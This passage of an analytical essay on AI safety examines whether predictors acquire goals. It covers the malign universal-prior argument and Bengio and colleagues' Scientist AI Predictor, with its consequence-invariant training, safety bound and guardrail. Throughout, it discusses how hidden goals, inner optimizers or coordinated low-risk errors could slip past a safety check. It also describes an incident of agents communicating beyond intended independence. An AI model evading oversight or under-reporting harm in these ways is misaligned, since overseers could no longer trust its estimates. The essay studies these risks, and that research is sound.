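Cutting the cable is the best tool call if success means a low error on what actually happens. The selector then has a goal in the full sense, like the forecaster that announces a certain shortage. If success instead means closing the gap from the original posterior, recalculating is best and cutting the cable is worst.

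The definition of J and the ban on counting downstream effects as success both support the stricter meaning. But that meaning gives no credit for testing the motor, or for finding a new document that changes the answer, because new evidence moves the answer away from the original posterior. Updating the posterior after each tool call and measuring the gap from there would make the test acceptable, but cutting the cable would also close the gap, and more easily than most tests, because its result is so easy to predict. It seems safer to let the learned selector choose only calculations, and to leave decisions about gathering evidence to the scaffold or to people, who can weigh the condition of the motor against the value of knowing it. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a tool-using agent for later work, so their rule is still only an outline.

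Even the strict version leaves the selector with one preference about the world. Renting a thousand processors for the current question could bring the answer closer to the posterior, and the rule as stated doesn't penalize renting them. A selector with that option would rank having more processors above having fewer, which is a goal under the working definition. The goal would be limited, because it would last for one question and disappear once the answer matched the posterior, but on a hard question the answer might never match, however many processors the selector obtained. Fixing the computing budget for each question in advance, and giving the selector no option that could raise it, would remove this preference and return the selector to choosing between A and B.

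## When the best-ranked hypothesis describes an agent

A fixed computing budget stops a search from preferring more hardware, but it doesn't limit what the best-ranked hypothesis can describe. Suppose a workshop machine stops every Friday at four. The diagnosis network might give its highest score to the hypothesis that an operator trips the breaker to go home early. That hypothesis describes someone with a goal, but the network ranks it first only because it fits the records. The network then predicts that the machine will stop again next Friday, which doesn't help the operator.

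The case is more troubling if the agent in the hypothesis can shape the predictions. A criterion that ranks hypotheses only by how well they explain the data might then select one whose predictions serve the agent's goal. Researchers have studied this problem in most detail for an idealized prediction method that no computer could run, but a more ordinary form arises in networks trained on human writing.

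### Short programs with inhabitants

The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, treats every computer program that prints a string of symbols as a hypothesis about the data. A program L bits long gets a weight proportional to 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. A program's running time does not affect its weight. To predict the next symbol, one discards the programs that have contradicted the data and adds up the weights of the rest. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes two well-known problems with this method. The weights depend on the choice of programming language, and no computer can calculate them. The usual replies are that the different versions converge as data accumulate and that computable approximations exist, but the paper argues that these replies are in tension.

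Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that the Solomonoff prior may be "malign". Mark Xu's longer exposition, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), uses the example of predicting what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and their surroundings. Another simulates the whole universe and picks out the person, which might take less code because the universe had a simple beginning. A third simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and decide what the program prints.

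The third program matters only if a short program can produce intelligent life. Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows simple rules but can generate very complex patterns. He allows about 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for a way of reading out a cell, and estimates 10 to 1,000 bytes for the whole program. That would be tiny compared with the data identifying an important decision made with the universal prior, which would take at least a million bytes. The 8 bytes for the starting pattern are a guess, since nobody has shown that such a small pattern can lead to intelligent life.

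The inhabitants must also want to influence other universes and realize that they can. If they discover that their physics amounts to a short program, they can infer that their actions affect the universal prior. They then have to guess which features of their world the program prints, and control those features. Because one early mistake would eliminate their program, they must print our data correctly until an important decision comes up, when they print whatever suits them.

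Suppose their program is 10 bits shorter than the shortest one that correctly models our universe, and both have matched all the data so far. Their program's posterior is 1,024/1,025, or about 0.999, so the inhabitants control the next prediction. If their program is 10 bits longer instead, its posterior is about 0.001, so a difference of a few bytes determines whether they control the prediction.

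Xu expects the inhabitants to have an advantage because they can ignore most of the places where they might be making predictions. They care only about universes that use a version of the prior favourable to them, perhaps one in a million to one in a billion, and only about important decisions, perhaps one in a thousand. Together these guesses narrow the possibilities by a factor of a billion to a trillion, or about 30 to 40 bits. An honest program can't narrow them this way and has to specify one camera or keyboard in a whole universe.

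Xu argues that a program can predict well and then mislead its user without extra code for the deception, because its code contains only the physics. The inhabitants work out the strategy themselves, much as a chess program can find a sacrifice that nobody wrote into it.

### Whether the inhabitants could succeed

In the comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano retells the story from the inhabitants' point of view. They find that their physics is a very simple Turing machine, a basic mathematical model of a computer. They study how other civilizations might define such a prior, then run high-energy experiments and build enormous structures that some possible output rule would record, but they never find out whether any of this works.

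A critic objected that the universe's inhabitants can't tell from inside it how the program prints. With 80 output instructions that might each write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing, there would be 3^80 possibilities, and intelligence couldn't narrow them down. Christiano replied that, likewise, only a tiny fraction of output rules would print the data from one particular camera, and that the inhabitants can try many channels at once. The comparison with the camera is fair because only the relative weights matter, but neither side calculated them.

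Running time is another obstacle. The prior ignores it, but the inhabitants would have to use resources that they could put toward other things they value. Xu suggests that they could use the same computation to try to influence many universes. He also considers whether civilizations with opposing aims would cancel each other out. A hundred of them could avoid this if each made an attempt with a probability of 1%.

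*Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), by nostalgebraist, raises a more basic difficulty. No computer can calculate the universal prior, so the inhabitants can't simulate anyone using it. They could simulate people using a practical approximation, but that would have to run the inhabitants' program among many others. A simulation that contains itself always falls behind, because every copy also has to simulate irrelevant galaxies. The inhabitants would therefore learn when somebody would read their output only after that moment had passed. A practical approximation would also favour fast programs, and theirs is extremely slow.

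A commenter answered that one of ten experts advising a government can guess whom the government will trust, and exploit this, without building a copy of it. This shows manipulation doesn't require a full simulation. But the expert can watch the government, while the inhabitants have to learn about their target by reasoning alone.

Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) concludes that the argument isn't obviously flawed. The universal prior doesn't account for the predictor being a computer inside the world, so under this prior it seems like a coincidence that the data come from a decision maker's sensors and not from the middle of a star. A hypothesis in which somebody in another universe deliberately simulates decision makers explains the coincidence with little added complexity. But that universe must also be simple, develop life fairly early and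 have vast computing power, and its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing others. The hypothesis that they will intervene also becomes less probable each time they pass up an opportunity. Wyeth guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice, which seems reasonable given how many separate guesses the argument depends on.

### From the ideal prior to a trained network

A trained network can't simulate a universe for billions of years. A speed prior can account for this limit by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A program that needs 2^100 steps then counts as 100 bits longer, which more than cancels a 40-bit advantage. Xu reports Hubinger's counterargument that a fast program might work by searching for a second program and running it, and that requiring the second program to be fast too could make the search longer. A penalty on total time could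 therefore still allow wasteful parts, and possibly malign ones.

In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one participant preferred to limit both the length and the running time of the programs. Such a predictor's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any efficient program on the list by at most that program's length in bits. If an honest program is 1,000 bits long, the bound on the extra loss is 1,000 bits. Another participant replied that a hypothesis with goals could stay within this bound and choose when to be wrong. Giving a probability of 1/1,024 to something that then happens adds 10 bits to the loss, so the bound allows a hundred such errors and doesn't restrict when they occur. If there are few important decisions, a hundred errors could be enough to spoil all of them.

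Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Xu's essay, argues that the problem could affect any sufficiently intelligent system that favours simple explanations and whose hypotheses directly concern its own observations, even if it doesn't use Solomonoff's prior. Such a system wouldn't need to simulate other universes, because it could estimate what kinds of civilization they tend to contain and what those civilizations would want to simulate. The workshop's network has no hypotheses of this kind, but a system that can reason about philosophy and physics could consider them.

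David Matolcsi tells a story about such a system in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024). People ask an honest oracle whether their president will be satisfied in ten years if they go to war with neighbouring aliens. By any normal calculation war looks better than giving in, but the oracle starts to wonder whether it is in a simulation. If it assigns probability 0.9 to being in a simulation whose operators make wars end badly, and a real war would satisfy the president with probability 0.8, its honest forecast for war is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and people who follow it will give in.

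Wyeth originally thought that this shouldn't count as an attack, because if a good prior gives simulators substantial probability, we should take them seriously too. This is reasonable if the oracle's 0.9 is justified. If the 0.9 comes from a quirk of the prior, the oracle will still use Bayes's rule correctly, but its advice will serve simulators who may not exist.

### Predicting people who want things

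Even ordinary hypotheses about text can describe agents, because people wrote the text for their own purposes. Suppose a network has learned to continue posts on a repair forum, and a technician types in an operator's report followed by "My advice is". Half of such posts come from mechanics, who recommend a new motor 30% of the time, and half come from salespeople on commission, who recommend one 90% of the time. The correct probability that the post continues by recommending a new motor is therefore 0.6.

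If the network writes that recommendation and the technician asks for more, it has to continue a post that already recommends a motor. The network's own output is now evidence about the post's imaginary author, and by Bayes's rule the probability that the author is a salesperson is 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. The network will probably continue with a sales pitch, and if the prompt mentions that the commission now applies to fuses, it will probably pitch fuses instead. Its criterion is still how accurately it predicts the next word. If asked for the probability that the motor has failed, the same network might correctly answer 0.50.

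Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that language models trained on next-word prediction may learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation, in ways that nobody specified or controls. Further training can strengthen a model's tendency to act. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found that models tuned with human feedback had become worse at predicting the next word of arbitrary documents. They suggested this may be because the tuned models follow implicit blueprints, which reduce randomness and keep long answers coherent. A good predictor of the repair forum has to assign a probability of 0.4 to advice other than a new motor, whereas a blueprint largely fixes the model's recommendation in advance. The models they tested are now old, and the trade-off may differ in current ones.

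Later work treats predicting and acting as separate abilities. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that a weather emulator or a video generator can model how a world changes without containing a planner, and that acting well also requires exploration, search and a specified reward. In *Social World Models* (2025), one language model chooses an action, another predicts how other agents will interpret it, and the first uses that prediction to revise the action. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) measures both abilities in the same model. At 710 points in simulated household tasks, it compares the probabilities the model gives to the true next observation and to a false one, and separately records which actions the model favours.

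These distinctions are harder to maintain for text than for weather, because predicted advice is itself advice once someone reads it that way.

### What an honest posterior would report

Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent, because conditioning on data does not give it an objective for its own outputs. If a malicious agent became the leading explanation of the data, people could find this out by asking the system for its explanations. The system would also become more cautious, because an honest posterior that gave the agent substantial probability would predict the harm the agent was likely to do.

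Suppose somebody asks for a wiring diagram, and the posterior probability that a saboteur will use it is 0.3. If the probability of harm is 0.5 with a saboteur and 0.001 without one, the overall probability of harm is about 0.15. A safety check that withholds any answer with a risk above 0.01 would withhold the diagram. Without the saboteur hypothesis, the estimated risk would be 0.001 and the check would release it.

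The reply works well here because the saboteur's actions are among the events being predicted. It also works for the salesperson if people ask about facts, and the Scientist AI design encourages this by recording most text as a claim someone made. It doesn't help if people ask the network to continue the post, because an accurate continuation is a sales pitch.

Christiano's inhabitants are a harder case, because their program also produces the estimate of harm. Suppose their program has a posterior probability of 0.999 and predicts no harm, while an honest program with the remaining 0.001 gives harm a probability of 0.5. The combined estimate is then 0.0005, and the check releases the answer. The reply applies to a posterior that "genuinely models a malicious agent and fits its effects", whereas this posterior fits the past data but misstates what will happen next. A network that reproduced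 this posterior perfectly would have no training error to correct.

The reply therefore depends on a prior that gives such programs little weight. Bengio and colleagues ask for a broad and neutral prior, and assume that mechanisms that could support a difficult harmful plan occupy a small part of the space of models. But their example of a neutral prior favours short descriptions, as Solomonoff's does. Under such a prior, one program can carry as much weight as 1,024 programs that are each 10 bits longer, so dangerous mechanisms would have to be both rare and no shorter to describe than the honest alternatives.

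The form of the design's hypotheses may give it some protection. Its causal models explain named facts, such as whether it rains in Montreal on a certain day, and not just the readings of one camera. A hypothesis might therefore gain less from explaining why the predictor is where it is, the advantage that worries Kosoy and Wyeth. It could still gain something by explaining why people recorded those particular facts. Bengio and colleagues treat whether the posterior recognizes the relevant hazards as a separate, unsettled question, and they don't analyze priors engineered to cause harm.

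The trained network can also depart from the posterior, as the network with the bonus for short explanations did. It might give plausible explanations while repeatedly underestimating harm. The paper uses a separate argument about training to bound the probability of such coordinated errors, because a neutral prior doesn't prevent them.

### Whose goal it is

If the salespeople leave the forum and somebody retrains the network on posts by mechanics alone, it can still rank possible authors by the same criterion, but it will no longer promote motors. The goal of selling motors therefore belongs to the authors whom the network's hypotheses describe, not to the criterion, just as the wish to go home early belongs to the operator.

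Describing a goal and carrying it out can still overlap inside a network. To continue a sales pitch well, the network has to find words that a salesperson would choose to make a sale. Those words are likely to come next because they help make the sale, and the network selects them because they are likely. No sale results if the technician reads the pitch only to learn how salespeople argue, but if a purchasing program orders whatever the text recommends, the combined system has the goal of selling motors.

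The inhabitants of Christiano's universe would have goals even if nobody used their predictions, because running their program means running the beings who make the choices. Matolcsi's oracle may contain no such beings, since it only estimates what the simulators would do. The people who give in to the aliens are responding to a threat, as they might to a blackmailer. The simulators' goal determines whether there is a war, even though it doesn't become the oracle's goal.

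## Whether training that ignores consequences keeps goals out

An exact posterior can describe salespeople and saboteurs without having their aims. But a trained network only approximates the posterior, and its errors might introduce a goal. Bengio and colleagues (2026) give the fullest argument that this won't happen in the Predictor, the part of Scientist AI that estimates probabilities. In their plan, the training data record who claimed what, only the posterior minimizes the training loss, and no part of training depends on the effects of the predictions. They argue that networks capable of serious harm are too rare for such training to produce one by accident.

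### Recording who said what

People write most text for their own reasons. Bengio and colleagues propose converting each piece of text into one of two kinds of record. A factual observation records a measurement, a proof or the output of a program. A "communication act" records that a certain source made a claim at a certain time. If a salesperson posts that a motor is dead, the record is that the salesperson wrote this, which is true even if the motor works.

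Whenever a record contains a claim, the Predictor must also estimate whether the claim is true, because its truth is one possible explanation of why somebody made it. Suppose the probability that the motor has failed is 0.5 before the Predictor sees a post calling it dead. If the post is by a salesperson who would call the motor dead 90% of the time if it had failed and 80% of the time if it hadn't, the probability rises only to 0.53. If it is by a mechanic who would call the motor dead 90% of the time if it had failed and 10% of the time if it hadn't, the probability rises to 0.90. Users then ask about the motor in the factual form, rather than asking what a forum member would write next.

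In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that current language models would start repeating a falsehood if it appeared often enough. Wiblin pointed out that they mostly reject conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed but said they still share biases that most people have. This suggests that the labels would help most with errors too common for anyone to flag.

The method works only if factual statements keep their ordinary meaning. Bengio and colleagues expect them to, because one fact can explain many records. For example, a failed motor explains the operator's report, the smell of burning and the mechanic's invoice. They treat this expectation as a premise that experiments should test. But "the motor has failed" might come to mean "a mechanic would conclude that the motor has failed", which fits nearly all the same records, except where mechanics are wrong.

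Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, admitted that he couldn't completely rule out a drift in meaning. He suggested checking that statements mean the same to the Predictor as to an ordinary language model. This check would catch bizarre meanings, but probably not a drift toward human opinion, because ordinary language models learn from what people write.

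### Training without a stake in the outcome

The training loss J has no formula yet, just the requirement that only the posterior for a fixed dataset can bring it to zero. More training should then bring the network closer to what the data support, though the data may support a wrong answer. Nobody can compute the posterior for most interesting questions, so training would penalize inconsistent answers instead of comparing answers with the posterior.

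Bengio and colleagues also require consequence-invariant training, which never rewards, ranks or chooses a network because of what its answers would cause. This rules out keeping the most successful forecaster, as the company did with its twenty, and it rules out rewards for future accuracy as well as for profit. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, because it is trained to predict what would follow if a given answer were issued, regardless of what it would otherwise have said.

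The results of released predictions may enter the dataset for a later network as ordinary records, which makes the rule hard to follow over a series of networks. A company whose Predictor causes customers losses will want to replace it with one that doesn't, but choosing the replacement for that reason is selection by consequences, which Bengio and colleagues also forbid. A developer would sometimes have to keep an unpopular network because it fits the old data best.

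The formal definition of consequence-invariant training uses symmetry. Suppose the prior treats two possible futures as equally likely. If the two are swapped throughout, the training process must treat the swapped version of a network exactly as it treats the original.

For example, suppose a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The Predictor announces the probability of a step up, and any announcement between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the actual probability, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A Predictor that announces 3/4 when the number is below 5 and 1/4 when it is above 5 will steer the number toward 5 while still forecasting accurately. An equally accurate Predictor could switch at −5 instead and steer the number there.

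A Predictor that stayed the same under the swap could do neither, because it would have to pull equally hard in opposite directions at mirrored positions. Bengio and colleagues point out that it could still steer toward 0, since the swap leaves 0 in place. They also accept that a partly trained network will make asymmetric errors, so they require symmetry only of the training process. If the starting weights are symmetric too, training can't favour 5 over −5, but every run could still produce one of these two Predictors, each with equal probability.

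If there were a thousand interchangeable targets, training would produce a Predictor that steers toward any given one in at most a thousandth of runs. This protects well against one specific disaster, but it doesn't prevent the network from having some target. Bengio and colleagues therefore need a further argument that networks likely to cause a given harm are rare to begin with.

### The safety bound

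The guardrail, the safety check on released answers, uses the Predictor's own estimates of a specified harm. The Predictor can therefore contribute much to that harm only if it underestimates the danger of its answers, usually many times. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, according to the posterior, its guarded answers would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a chosen limit. A limit of 1 lets the odds grow by a factor of about 2.7.

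In their example, the Predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, each of whom has 100 critical turns in their conversations. If one network in a hundred made an error on any given critical turn, and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make an error on all 10,000 turns. Bengio has made the same point with Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a player must find a hundred good moves, random play succeeds with probability 10^−200.

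These figures are only illustrations. Training also produces accurate networks that random weights would almost never give, so Bengio and colleagues sort networks into bands by their loss and compare only those in the same band. Their theorem states that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest fraction of networks that are dangerous in any band of loss when the weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction in any band. Suppose at most one random network in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training never multiplies that fraction by more than a thousand. Then at any given step, at most one training run in a million has produced a dangerous Predictor.

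The proof takes a weighted average over the bands, so how useful the bound is depends on the size of the two factors. If there are finitely many bands and training reaches only networks that random weights could in principle produce, some value of C_bad always satisfies the definition, but it may be so large that the bound exceeds 1.

R_shell is easy to misread. Bengio explained the guarantee to 80,000 Hours by asking what evil could come from a randomly initialized network. His question is reassuring about the high-loss bands, which contain nearly all random networks. But the random networks in a low-loss band are the extremely rare ones that predict as well as trained networks, so incompetence can't be what makes them safe. Bengio and colleagues recognize that they need the stronger claim that these competent networks are safe too, and they support it with a geometric argument.

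### The geometry of errors

An appendix to the paper refines the bound for each band of loss:

fraction dangerous ≤ exp(K_training + K_start + ln N − dΨ)

Here d is the effective number of dimensions in which networks in the band can differ from the posterior. If errors on different questions vary independently, d is close to the number of possible questions. Ψ measures how quickly dangerous networks become rarer as d grows, and N is the number of error patterns that could lead to the harm. K_start accounts for random weights that produce dangerous networks more often than a neutral reference distribution does. K_training accounts for features available to the training process, such as gradients, that happen to correlate with danger. Dangerous networks are rare if dΨ is much larger than the sum of the other terms.

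In the simplest case, errors are equally likely in every direction. Suppose m of the d dimensions are relevant to the harm, and a network is dangerous if at least a share v of its squared error lies in them. The average share is r = m/d. If v is greater than r, the fraction of dangerous networks is at most

exp{−(d/2) × [v ln(v/r) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − r))]}

With 1,000 dimensions, 10 of them relevant to harm, and a threshold of 0.5, the expression in square brackets is about 1.61. Multiplying by 500 gives a bound of about e^−807. With only 20 dimensions, the average share equals the threshold, so the formula gives no bound, and by symmetry half of the networks would be dangerous.

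| Effective dimensions | Relevant to harm | Average share of error | Upper bound on the dangerous fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.50 | None |
| 40 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 8 × 10^−12 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | e^−807, about 10^−351 |

A network answers an astronomical number of possible questions with the same weights, so one mistaken assumption about lonely users could affect thousands of answers. If that assumption alone caused all 10,000 errors in the chatbot example, and one network in a hundred made the assumption, one in a hundred would make every error. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the exponent can shrink sharply if harmful errors lie in directions along which networks vary easily.

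The threshold also depends on the loss. Suppose the harm requires a certain amount of squared error in the relevant dimensions. If the total error is twice that amount, v is 0.5. If it is a hundred times that amount, v is 0.01, and even 1,000 dimensions give no bound. If the total is below that amount, no network in the band can be dangerous. The calculation is therefore most reassuring late in training, provided the loss gives enough weight to questions about harm, which Bengio and colleagues require separately.

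They also offer a simpler argument to readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and its risk approaches the posterior's. This argument still assumes that the posterior itself is safe behind the guardrail. Somebody would have to check that assumption for each use, because a hundred answers that each add 0.05 to the log-odds of harm could multiply the odds by about 150.

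### If an optimizer emerges anyway

Bengio and colleagues consider the worry that training might create an inner optimizer, which *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls a mesa-optimizer. They reply that the bound is the same whatever produces the harmful answers, though they don't claim that an inner optimizer is impossible. An inner optimizer would have to reveal its aims in the system's written explanations or sustain a coordinated pattern of errors, which raises the loss and which few networks have. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next.

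But coordination doesn't require memory. Copies of a Predictor that all report a low risk whenever an answer isolates the user are coordinated without communicating, and the rule they follow is short. Suppose random weights favour simple functions, so that each extra bit of description halves a network's share of its band. If the rule takes 30 extra bits, about one network in a billion has it, whether the rule affects ten answers or ten thousand, which is far more common than one in 10^20,000.

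To predict a saboteur, the Predictor may have to search for actions that serve the saboteur's aims. Hubinger suggested that it could reuse that search to make its own plans. If so, redirecting the search might take far fewer bits to describe than building a new one, though it is unclear how many fewer in a real network.

Bengio and colleagues can reply that nothing in their training rewards the redirection and that the loss penalizes the resulting errors. The reply is strong when observations expose the errors. But when few observations bear on an answer, training relies more on consistency, so a set of false answers that agree with one another may raise the loss only slightly.

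### Errors that training happens to favour

Trained networks aren't random draws, even within a band. Consequence-invariant training removes one reason that dangerous networks might become more common, but C_bad has to account for all such reasons.

For example, training might favour the diagnosis network's bonus for short explanations. If serious accidents usually have long causal chains, as when a worn bearing makes a motor seize and a belt snaps and hits somebody, the network would systematically underestimate their risk. If half of the trained networks had this bias, but only one in a million random networks with the same loss did, C_bad would be at least 500,000, even though training used no information about consequences.

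A Predictor with this bias could be dangerous without having a goal. The safety argument does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, but this Predictor's mistakes would all be in the same direction.

Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing networks with similar losses to see whether gradients or other training features predict which ones show a stand-in for dangerous behaviour. If these features do predict it, C_bad may be large. Researchers could also search a narrow band for dangerous networks. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

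### Whether counting networks is informative

People have also used counting to argue that training will probably produce dangerous systems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed one such argument in a 2023 report on AI systems that might fake good behaviour during training. According to this argument, many different long-term goals would give a system a reason to fake good behaviour, while relatively few would make it behave as its developers want. If training picks from everything that performs well, it seems likely to pick a system that is faking. Carlsmith gave some weight to a loose version of the argument that doesn't assume every goal is equally likely.

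Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that similar reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. Suppose a network learns to sort 1,000 cases into two classes by training on 600 of them. There are 2^400 ways to classify the other 400, and fewer than one in 10^60 of these gets at least 90% of those 400 right. Yet when the classes follow a simple pattern, trained networks often do that well.

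Defenders of counting reply that one should count weight settings or programs instead of possible sets of answers. Simple functions correspond to far more settings than complicated ones, so counting settings can predict generalization.

R_shell uses this better measure, since it counts networks according to how often random weights produce them. But the figure of e^−807 assumes that all directions of error are equally likely, and K_start has to correct for the difference. In the sorting example, a similar correction would have to be about 150 for 400 dimensions. Corrections can therefore be large when there are many dimensions. Bengio and colleagues, however, expect theirs to depend on the much smaller number of dimensions relevant to harm.

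This doesn't show that random weights favour dangerous Predictors. An honest Predictor may well be simpler than one that is honest with a harmful exception, and if so, a preference for simplicity would help. But a count over directions of error can be wrong by a factor of 10^60, so the tiny probabilities are not good evidence until somebody measures the corrections.

### Beliefs that the system can't put into words

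A Predictor might also contain information that its answers leave out. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a network to report what it internally represents as true. Bengio and colleagues address part of this problem by having the system explain its answers with statements in ordinary language, each with a probability. People can then check whether the statements support the answer. But some internal representations may not correspond to any statement, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an inner optimizer could use them to influence answers about safety.

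In his talk, Bengio said that the Predictor might withhold something it knows but wouldn't lie when it expressed high confidence. That would be enough for a guardrail that refuses whenever the answer about harm is uncertain. But the claim holds only in the limit of enough data and computing power, and even then the paper's guarantee allows exceptions on a vanishing share of questions. A hundred critical questions among a billion are a ten-millionth of the total, so all of them could be exceptions.

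### Criticism and evidence so far

The forum post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* criticizes the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues because the system, if asked how to cure cancer, might describe steps that include building an agent to do it. Fornasiere and colleagues would let public users ask only factual questions, and none about how agents behave. Another instance of the system would filter out questions whose answers were likely to cause significant harm. These limits might keep the cancer answer from the public, but people with fuller access could still ask for it.

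The post also argues that a system can't learn the correct causal model without acting or making causal assumptions. For instance, if workshops that oil their motors have fewer failures, the oil may prevent failures, or those workshops may be more careful about everything. A commenter replied that some useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The response was that a system relying on human descriptions would only index existing knowledge.

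Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the training data could include records of what happened when any agent acted. The system could then learn about oil from a trial someone else ran. This answers the claim that the system would have to act for itself, but its knowledge would still depend on which trials people chose to run. The post's more persuasive argument is that developers who let their systems explore may get ahead.

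LawZero doesn't appear to have published results from a Predictor trained in this way. In the interview, Bengio described two kinds of planned experiment. One would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion weights, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other would continue training a larger existing model with the new loss and the labelled data. This would be much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantee wouldn't apply because it requires training from scratch. Ideally, the model would become less deceptive as this training continued, without losing ability.

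Ability has already proved difficult to measure. Bengio said most of the open models his team tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on any data. He suspects their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks.

The design is also unfinished. The 2026 paper sets requirements for labelling sources but gives no complete algorithm. It also leaves open exactly how the informal ban on rewarding consequences relates to the formal symmetry. MATS's *LawZero*, a page for applicants to a research programme, invites projects on labelling and on estimating uncertainty. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components.

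Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, would add independent verification, monitoring and limits on tools to the Predictor. They describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software service. Those agents were trying to complete tasks, so the incident isn't direct evidence about a Predictor. But the safety bound covers only a single Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave interactions between several Predictors for later work.

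### A harmless Predictor could still have a goal

If C_bad × R_shell were tiny, training would rarely produce a Predictor whose guarded answers made the specified harm much more likely. But the Predictor could still have a goal. For example, it might bias its forecasts so that workshops buy from a particular supplier, which wouldn't count as dangerous if the specified harm was injury. It might also have a harmful goal but be unable to achieve it.

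Lu and Bengio write that the design removes incentives for the Predictor to manipulate people. Training does not reward manipulation, but a network could still acquire a tendency that training never rewarded. The introduction on LawZero's website, by Bengio and colleagues, says the Predictor has "no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions, while the full paper claims, more carefully, that nobody gives it a stake.

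Consequence-invariant training directly supports one version of the claim that the Predictor has no goal. If someone changed only the effects of released predictions, the fixed dataset would stay the same and training would produce the same network. By the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, the Predictor and its training therefore have no goal concerning those effects, whatever the values of C_bad and R_shell.

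That result doesn't rule out a goal that arose by accident in the finished network. Researchers could look for one by varying the stated consequences of an answer in the prompt, but they would need to include questions unlike those in training, because an accidental goal might affect only a few answers.
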